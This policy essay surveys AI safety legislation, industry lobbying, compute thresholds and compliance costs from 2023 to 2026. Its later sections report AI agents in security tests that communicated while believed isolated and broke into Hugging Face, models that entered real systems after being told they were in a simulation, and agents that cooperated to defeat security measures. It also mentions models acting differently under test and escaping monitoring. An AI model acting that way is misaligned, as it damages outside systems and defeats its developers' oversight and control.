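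In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden for three years state laws on the development of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The House Democrats' AI commission opposed the 269-page draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry, campaign groups and unions.

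Pre-emption would have helped some small companies. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) lists California's AB 2013 among the laws to be overridden. AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and it is a better example for the barrier account than SB 53 because it applies even to a three-person start-up.

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks rewriting the part on advanced models and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new under secretary of commerce. The audit requirement goes further than SB 53, and the bill overrides fewer state laws than the draft. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases, which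 collects congressional press statements. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the bill's pre-emption of state laws and to the lack of a way for employees to report violations.

Proposals became stricter after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. A bipartisan bill that cited the attack would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. A Senate draft in September would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The power to block models resembles the licensing Altman proposed in 2023. Neither bill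 had become law by the November elections.

| Rule | Who wanted it | Who resisted | What changed | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing, 2023 | OpenAI, Microsoft, two senators | IBM, Google, Meta's chief AI scientist, Marc Andreessen | Congress never voted on it | Developers of every size |
| EU AI Act and code, 2023 to 2025 | European Parliament | France, Germany, Italy, Mistral; later Meta | Lighter duties, with details left to a code | Start-ups, and laboratories with existing safety frameworks |
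| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Safety groups, Musk, and Anthropic after changes | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | The governor vetoed it | The largest developers |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Safety groups, Anthropic | Trade groups; OpenAI wanted another way to comply | No audits, and fines of at most $1 million | Small developers, and laboratories with existing frameworks |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Safety groups, state legislators | Andreessen Horowitz, trade groups | Top fine cut from $30 million to $3 million; revenue replaced spending as the test | Large laboratories, and rich start-ups with few sales |
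| Order against state laws, 2025 | Trump administration, Andreessen Horowitz | State governments, safety groups | Threats of lawsuits and lost funds, while state laws stay in force | Companies under state rules, if the states give way |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Its sponsors from both parties, Public Knowledge | Some safety groups | Fewer state laws overridden than in the draft, and independent audits | Nobody yet |

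Companies failed to stop binding rules in Europe, California or New York, and Congress repeatedly refused to override the states. But whenever a legislature considered both a strict version and a mild one, the mild one became law.

### What the studies of capture measured

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, before SB 1047. They left out anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose models, to avoid asking the industry about itself. Most of the experts feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three interviews included any discussion of companies using rules against competitors. One of these experts, an economist, thought that barriers to entry did not matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

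The experts mostly described persuasion when asked how companies exert influence. They named agenda-setting, which means deciding what officials worry about and which remedies they consider, in 15 interviews. Lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13, and influence over academics in 10. Fewer mentioned donations, but the interviews took place before the industry set up its large campaign funds.

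The study interviewed seventeen people, picked partly through personal contacts, so it cannot show how common any of this is. Its main finding is what informed outsiders feared in early 2024. The laws that followed mostly moved in the direction they feared.

Birhane and colleagues listed 27 ways to capture policy, in five categories, drawing on earlier research and press reports. They then read 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They marked 249 instances of capture. The most common kinds were trying to shape the debate and evading existing law. Companies and governments most often argued that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, or that it harms the national interest.

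The count of 249, about two and a half per article, is weak evidence of the extent of capture. Journalists report on lobbying more when a law is close to a vote, so articles from those weeks will mention it often. Some of the mechanisms are ordinary politics, since a company may sincerely believe that a rule will stifle innovation, and may be right. Much of the "elusion of law" concerns copyright and privacy disputes that courts had not settled. Birhane and colleagues want officials to treat capture as an emergency, but the articles cannot show whether any law would have been different without the companies' efforts. The successive drafts of SB 53 and RAISE are better evidence for their view.

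### Lobbying and election money

Industry has many more lobbyists than its critics. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of American lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023, and industry employed 85% of them. In Brussels, 77% of the meetings on AI that senior Commission officials registered that year were with industry.

Disclosure reports show that OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic spent $280,000 and $720,000. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent more than $26 million that year, though much of it concerned other subjects, such as children's use of social media. The reports name the bills a company lobbied on but not what it asked for, so they don't show when Anthropic and Meta lobbied for opposite outcomes.

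Election spending is easier to interpret because the rival groups state their aims. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state rules. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes its aim as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also large donors. These donations came from individuals and investors, not from OpenAI itself. Meta separately set aside $65 million for state elections.

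A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given at least $20 million to a non-profit connected with the network, on condition that the money is not spent on elections, and that Amodei gave $1 million himself. The condition may matter little, because Anthropic's money reduces what the non-profit needs from other donors for its non-election work, and those donors can then give more to campaigns.

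Using federal election records, Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Of this, $21.3 million, or 42%, went on a single candidate, Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th congressional district. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives higher figures, of more than $8.1 million against him and about $15 million for him. The gap may come from different cut-off dates or from what each count includes.

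Bores lost in June, although his supporters had outspent his opponents by nearly two to one. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future got rid of a candidate it disliked but not his policy. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

Both networks then became cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future put most of its money into safe seats, where a donation earns a future member's gratitude but cannot change the result. It spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost, as did most of the Republicans either network backed in close races, in a bad year for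 the party. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In all, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats.

The industry's money may have had an effect even where its candidates lost. Leading the Future modelled itself on the crypto industry's fund, which aimed to make politicians afraid of being the next target, and election results don't show when a legislator quietly drops a bill out of fear. However, R Street counted more than 1,500 AI bills in state legislatures in one year, which suggests that few legislators have been frightened off so far.

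The source of some money is also unclear. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

### What the rules would cost a newcomer

SB 53 and the RAISE Act set two thresholds, one for the computation used to train a model and one for the developer's revenue. A developer that has not trained a model with more than 10^26 operations has no duties under either law. A developer that has trained such a model but has annual revenue of $500 million or less has lighter duties. The law firm ZwillGen explains that SB 53 requires this developer to publish a report with each new model that includes its release date, languages and intended uses. SB 53 also requires it to report serious safety incidents. Only a developer above both thresholds must write and follow a full safety framework.

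Both laws count the computing used for later modifications as well as for the original training, so a start-up that adapts another company's very large open model may need a lawyer to tell it whether they apply. Even if they do, its low revenue would exempt it from the most expensive duties.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the cost of SB 53, but estimates for similar rules give a range. The reporting rule proposed under Biden's order, which never took effect, would have taken each company 333 hours in the first year by the government's estimate. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* asked three chatbots to redo the sum, and they answered 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. A chatbot's guess is poor evidence, but even the highest would cost only $285,000 at $250 an hour. The memo *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) assumed that a developer would need five full-time staff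 for three months to meet the European Parliament's proposed duties for one model. At $400,000 a year each:

5 × ¼ × $400,000 = $500,000

Outside evaluators would add to that. A deliberately high estimate is $20 million a year, assuming a company needs 40 full-time staff and $4 million of outside help. The table compares both estimates with two levels of annual revenue and with a $1 billion training run. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

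| Compared with | Compliance at $500,000 a year | Compliance at $20 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| A $1 billion training run | 0.05% | 2% |
| $500 million of revenue, where the full duties begin | 0.1% | 4% |
| $14 billion of revenue, Anthropic's annual rate in early 2026 | 0.004% | 0.14% |

Because the cost is fixed, the high estimate would burden a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue more than it would burden Anthropic. But any company that can pay for a frontier training run can pay this too, so the barrier-to-entry explanation fails for SB 53 and RAISE. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes the same argument for basing rules on computing power.

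*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites some estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could cost as much as €400,000, or add up to 17% to development costs. Those figures are for systems with high-risk uses, which small companies often make, and €400,000 could put a company with ten employees out of business. *Automated Compliance* (2026) proposes easing this burden by delaying some rules until AI can do most of the paperwork, which would help small firms most.

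Independent audits, liability and approval before release could also favour large companies, and not only because of the expense. If only a few firms can audit a frontier model, a start-up may wait behind bigger customers. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors tie its duties to a developer's spending on AI research so that "smaller innovators" escape them, as one sponsor puts it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte). A spending test could still cover a rich start-up with no sales; New York's final law avoids this.

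### Sincerity and self-interest

The laboratories say they support rules because they believe the risks are real. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said the public needs protection from a technology that is new and still largely mysterious. Amodei replied to Sacks in October 2025 that SB 53 exempts small companies, and that Anthropic sells to start-ups and would gain nothing by harming them.

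Some of this concern about safety is easy to believe. Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on accidents in AI systems in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, when there was no market to protect. But people can profit from beliefs they sincerely hold, and those beliefs may make it harder for them to notice when a proposal suits their company better than the public.

A company's support for a rule is weak evidence of its motives when it would have to change almost nothing to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to copy what they already do, so that their competitors have to match it. SB 53 exempts start-ups, so the competitors that would have to catch up are other large companies with weaker safety practices. Anthropic's endorsement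 of SB 53 is therefore consistent with either concern for safety or a wish to burden competitors.

Anthropic's opposition to the ten-year ban on state laws and its donations to Public First are somewhat better evidence of belief, because it took those positions against a hostile administration and most of its own industry. But a reputation for safety also attracts staff and business customers, so the company stood to gain from them too.

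Private lobbying would be more revealing than public statements. Wei and colleagues note that many companies support AI regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. Outsiders can tell what Anthropic and OpenAI each asked for on SB 1047 because their letters became public. If legislatures published every company's suggested amendments, outsiders could check whether a company that praised a bill had also asked to remove its audits or penalties. Tracking companies' positions over time is useful too. OpenAI called for licensing when it was well ahead, and two years later it called pre-release approval disastrous.

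The strongest evidence that a company backs safety rules for reasons other than self-interest would be its support for a rule that could stop its own most profitable product. The September Senate draft would let the government block a model before release, so a company that supported it only to burden rivals would risk having the same power used against itself. Self-interest would be a poor explanation if a laboratory asked for the government to have that power, kept asking after officials had used it on one of the laboratory's own models, and accepted outside auditors it could not choose. No company has yet had to decide whether to do this.

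## AI safety rules that fell behind the technology, 2023 to 2026

The laws that came out of the lobbying in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany all identify the most powerful AI models by whether their training used more than a set number of operations. In 2026, California's threshold turned out to miss some of the best models on the market, and a separate gap in its law meant that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in at Hugging Face.

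### Why lawmakers counted operations

Officials wanted a test that a company could apply before it trained a model. Nobody knows exactly what a model can do until training ends, but the developer decides in advance how much computation to use. Research since 2020 had found that models improved fairly predictably with more computation. A large training run is also hard to hide because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks. A high computation threshold spares universities and most start-ups.

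The number of operations is the number of chips, multiplied by the speed of each chip, the length of the run, and the fraction of top speed that the chips achieve. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second. If a company runs 25,000 of them for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% of top speed, the total is:

25,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 million × 0.4 = 7.8 × 10^25 operations

At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $108 million. Its compute would be almost eight times the EU's threshold and just under California's.

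In October 2023, President Biden ordered reports on training runs above 10^26 operations. No company had announced a model trained with that much computation, so the drafters were aiming at the next generation. Two years later, California used the same threshold in SB 53, which defines a frontier model as one trained using "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations".

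The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is "presumed to have high impact capabilities", and therefore to carry that risk, when its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. A developer can contest this presumption by arguing that its large model does not carry that risk, and the European Commission can add a smaller model because of its abilities or number of users. California's definition depends only on its computation threshold, so officials there have no such discretion.

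### Leading models below California's line

In December 2026 Anthropic published figures that undercut California's choice of 10^26 operations as its threshold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer operations than that. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The totals include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good answers, as a forum user noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

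Anthropic probably still falls under SB 53. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the same forum post, pointed out that "most" leaves room for exceptions and guessed that the Mythos and Fable models exceeded the threshold. If he is right, Anthropic is a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one. But most of the duties apply only to models above the threshold, as the table shows.

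| Duty in SB 53 | Who has it | What happens for a model under 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | The framework need not cover the model |
| Publish a report with each new model | All frontier developers | No report due |
| Tell the state about critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | No report due if only this model is involved |
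| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally | Large frontier developers | The summaries can leave the model out |
| Protect employees who report catastrophic risks | All frontier developers | Protection continues, but the law defines such risks by reference to frontier models |

The California State Assembly also describes the framework as one that "applies to the developer's frontier models". The law does not cover a company that never crosses the threshold, even if its models are very capable and its revenue is large.

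The gap may be narrower than the table suggests. Later modifications count toward the threshold, so a model that its developer updates several times could cross it without any single large training run. The law does not settle whether a small model trained on a larger one's output must include the larger one's operations in its total. Anthropic also publishes safety reports on its main models voluntarily, though a company can legally stop doing so. The EU's duties still apply to most of these models, since its threshold is ten times lower.

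The problem will grow. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. If that continues, the computation needed after t years is:

C(t) = C(0) / 3^t

Suppose the computation needed to train a model to a given ability fell threefold each year. An ability that took 3 × 10^26 operations at first would take 10^26 after one year, which is California's threshold, and 1.1 × 10^25 after three years, just above the EU's.

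A fixed threshold also comes to cover too many companies, because computation keeps getting cheaper and smaller companies can afford to cross it. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, made this complaint in October 2026 about a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25, which he said Anthropic had written. In his post, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He later said the figure was about 100 times below that of leading models and would favour richer laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

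Kaplan's figures, published four days after that second remark, show that most of the year's Claude models were trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. But Sacks was right about cost. At the prices above, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million. Compliance at $500,000 a year would add less than 4% to that, while the deliberately high estimate of $20 million would more than double it. A low threshold therefore needs a revenue test like California's, or it becomes the barrier to newcomers that critics of safety rules fear.

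### Break-ins that the new laws did not reach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, which investigated, found that about 1,200 agents were communicating while OpenAI believed they were isolated, and that about 700 joined the attack. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during security tests, after testers had told them everything was simulated. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents.

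SB 53 had been in force since January, but state officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet its reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's definition of a critical incident can easily exclude a break-in that hurts nobody. The theft of a model or a loss of control over one counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A model that deceives its own developer counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke deception and materially raises a catastrophic risk.

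SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have come closer to requiring OpenAI to report the break-in. It covered cases where a large model acted on its own in ways no user had asked for and this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could still have argued that one break-in did not raise that risk. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, told Pho that Newsom should have kept the original version.

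Other laws were no more useful. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027. The EU act excludes models that a company uses only for research before release, so it may not apply to an unreleased model in a test. The main federal hacking law, from 1986, punishes people who intentionally break into computers, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to attack Hugging Face.

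Officials therefore fell back on older powers. The Federal Trade Commission used its long-standing power over unfair and deceptive business practices to subpoena OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, as it confirmed in mid-October. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives under the same power. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. Ordinary liability law, which covers foreseeable harm, has no compute threshold and applies to developers of any size.

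Dickinson prefers this reliance on existing law. It lets officials act without waiting for a new statute, but only after the harm has occurred. The state sued four months after the break-in, and a ruling that establishes what safeguards other developers need could take years.

California has also begun to fix its own law. Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) of 18 September cited apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI, and agents that had worked together to defeat security measures. It revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the resulting recommendations, which came out on 18 November. Under these, the state would set baseline standards, whereas SB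 53 lets each company write its own. Developers would undergo independent testing during training and before release, and would report more kinds of incident. The state could order an emergency shutdown and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its successor without human input.

Most of these proposals need new legislation. The shutdown power, which CalMatters put in the headline of *Newsom touts an AI kill switch* (2026), would also be difficult in practice, because the state would need staff who can tell within hours whether a shutdown is warranted.

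### What Europe postponed

The EU postponed some duties, but not the ones for the most powerful models. The rules on high-risk uses of AI were due to start in August 2026. After the Commission proposed a delay, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to start them in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as machinery.

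The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

Companies had lobbied to delay the high-risk rules, but they also had a legitimate reason. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards for complying with those rules, so companies would have faced legal duties without knowing how to meet them. Here the government's own preparations had fallen behind. Tying the postponement to the publication of the standards would have addressed this problem more precisely than a fixed date, which gives industry more time whether or not it needs it.

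### Pauses that companies chose

OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed frontier training without live internet access and built a system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate is probably so small because Anthropic can use the staff and chips freed by the delay to look for better training methods, which then make the run more productive.

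A more effective slowdown would have to apply to that research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, also from the AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. They also propose a 15% cap on the share used to make models more capable. In their example, a company that spends 64% this way would have to move more than three-quarters of that computing power to serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very fast progress driven by AI improving itself) by a year, and think even that would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover. The estimates of days and of a year both come from models of something that has never happened, so the contrast between them is more informative than either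 figure.

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree not to go below a given pretraining loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a loss of −ln(0.25), or about 1.39.

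Kaplan welcomed the proposal but objected that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss alone would also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which carries its own alignment risks. Anthropic wants outside evaluators to consider several measures together, including what finished models can do, whether they can escape monitoring, and what share of the research AI does. It has published a first set of such figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

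Companies acted faster than any legislature, and they know most about what went wrong. But a voluntary pause offers no protection against self-interest, since the company decides when it starts, how long it lasts and what counts as a good enough fix. Amodei seems to accept this. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles he wants in legislation, which include audits, evaluators with the access of employees, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

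### Acting on a small chance of catastrophe

An energy-policy researcher writing in Resources, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future, argues for acting early by comparing AI with climate change. Both could do irreversible harm worldwide, and for both the chance of the worst outcome is unknown. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that a serious response to climate change is justified even if catastrophe is unlikely, because the worst outcomes have "fat tails". The researcher adds that the risks from AI could arrive within years, not decades, leaving less time to prepare.

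A tail is fat when the chance of a disaster falls more slowly than its size grows. In the made-up example below, the disaster in each row is ten times as bad as the one above. It is a fifth as likely in the fat-tailed case and a hundredth as likely in the thin-tailed case.

| Damage | Chance, fat tail | Expected loss | Chance, thin tail | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% | $100 million | 10% | $100 million |
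| $10 billion | 2% | $200 million | 0.1% | $10 million |
| $100 billion | 0.4% | $400 million | 0.001% | $1 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.08% | $800 million | 0.00001% | $0.1 million |

If the distribution of losses has a thin tail, the smallest disaster accounts for most of the expected loss, and officials can ignore larger ones. But more than half of the expected loss comes from an event with a chance of less than one in a thousand when the tail is fat. Waiting for evidence is then a poor strategy, because officials learn little about an event that rare from years without a catastrophe.

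The argument's weakness is that nobody knows which column describes AI. The economist William Nordhaus argued in 2011 that Weitzman's strongest result held only under special conditions. Climate scientists also have far more data than AI researchers. The argument also doesn't settle which policy to choose. Carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, so a government can tax each tonne. Computation was the nearest equivalent for AI, but Kaplan's figures show that the same number of operations can produce very different models a year apart.

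Several examples support waiting to regulate. In 1992 Congress passed a home-taping law requiring digital recorders to limit copying, and the personal computer soon made it mostly obsolete. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, warn that detailed mandates can freeze early assumptions into law, which fairly describes the 10^26 compute threshold. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes much the same problem as Collingridge and calls it an "evidence dilemma".

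So far, the early AI laws have been too narrow. SB 53 has cost developers little, and after one year the strongest objection to it is how much it missed. This supports early rules that gather information, but it doesn't show that early licensing would have worked. A licensing agency using SB 53's threshold would have missed the same models while requiring approval for others.

### Preparing to regulate

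In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) try to avoid the dilemma by proposing that governments hold off on heavy rules but build the staff, information and legal powers to regulate well if the need becomes clear. They assume that AI as important as the Industrial Revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody can predict its abilities or risks, that its military uses will make some oversight unavoidable, and that competent institutions take years to build. They cite the official solar forecasts as a warning that institutions misjudge exponential growth.

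Winter and Bullock's proposal is "radical" in its budget. They would have governments spend almost unlimited money, reasoning that a measure with a 95% chance of being useless is still worthwhile if it has a 5% chance of helping with a change this large. A $10 billion programme with a 5% chance of success breaks even if success is worth $200 billion, far less than an industrial revolution would be worth. But this calculation assumes that the stakes are that high, and the same assumption would justify almost any programme. Supporters of synthetic fuel spoke of national survival when they asked for $88 billion. The better argument for spending on regulators is that if the spending proves to be a mistake, a government can close a testing office far more easily than it can abandon a half-built plant.

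An agency that can test models itself is somewhat protected against capture, because it does not have to take a company's word, as the EPA did with Cello Energy and the Department of Energy did with Solyndra. But the experts it needs mostly work for AI companies or may soon do so. *Trust but Verify* discloses its contributors' later employers. One writer is now at Anthropic, another is at the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser is at OpenAI. The disclosure is good practice and does not show that any of them gave biased advice, but it does show how small the pool of experts is. Rules on how soon a regulator can join a company she has overseen would help, though they would also make recruiting harder.

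This approach depends on information, and the events of 2026 exposed a gap in what developers must report. *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a law meant to generate evidence for later policy, but SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the most informative incident of the law's first year. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's, so a narrow definition of a reportable incident in one state can easily spread. Developers could report near misses, as airlines and nuclear plants already do, with little burden and without anyone having to guess a threshold of harm.

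### Thresholds, tests and expiry dates

The simplest way to fix an outdated threshold is to let a regulator change it. The European Commission can amend the EU's 10^25 figure without a new act, unless the Parliament or the member states object. SB 1047 would have let a California agency replace its threshold from January 2027. An early draft of SB 53 let the attorney general update its definition of a large developer, but under the final law the Department of Technology can only recommend changes each year, starting by January 2027, and the legislature has to pass them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which guided SB 53, had advised officials to make thresholds adaptable.

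Officials with the power to change the threshold could change it for the wrong reasons. Companies lobbied to raise the EU's figure while the act was under negotiation, and few members of the public would notice a technical amendment. The cellulosic biofuel waiver worked best when the law set out exactly what had to happen, which suggests a safeguard. A law could tie the threshold to a published measure, such as the smallest amount of computation used for any of the previous year's ten most capable models. Officials would then have to defend any departure from the formula in public. Germany's automatic cuts to solar payments worked on the same principle.

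A law based on capability tests could directly target the abilities that worry people by covering any model that scores above a set level on tests of hacking or biology, however much compute its training used. But a developer learns the result only after training, scores depend on the test setup, and a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. A compute threshold could therefore remain as an early warning, with test results determining which duties apply.

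Safety tests are less open to lobbying over definitions, but the testers can be pressured instead. California now has a framework for certifying independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026) reports that dozens of countries want mandatory audits and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. An auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, as credit rating agencies were with mortgage bonds before 2008. If the state assigned auditors and paid them from a levy on the whole industry, they would not lose their next contract for writing a harsh report.

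A law can also regulate companies instead of models. A proposed California ballot initiative, which the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) summarised in January, would create a commission to oversee "frontier AI companies", defined by their scale and their research in the state. A company could not escape oversight by training its models more efficiently. But a small company with a dangerous model would fall outside the definition, so the commission would need the power to add individual developers, as the European Commission can add models. That power would need published criteria too, because companies would have a strong incentive to suggest their rivals.

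Expiry dates affect subsidies and safety rules differently. Congress let the tax credit for wind power lapse several times between 1999 and 2013 and revived it each time, because the companies that received it had a strong incentive to lobby for renewal. With a safety rule, the organised side is the companies that must comply, and they could end the rule just by blocking a renewal vote. Automatic expiry therefore suits a tax break for servers or a federal ban on state AI laws better than a duty to report incidents. For the reporting duty, a compulsory review that keeps the old rule in force until the legislature replaces it would force the same reconsideration without letting companies end the rule by blocking a vote.
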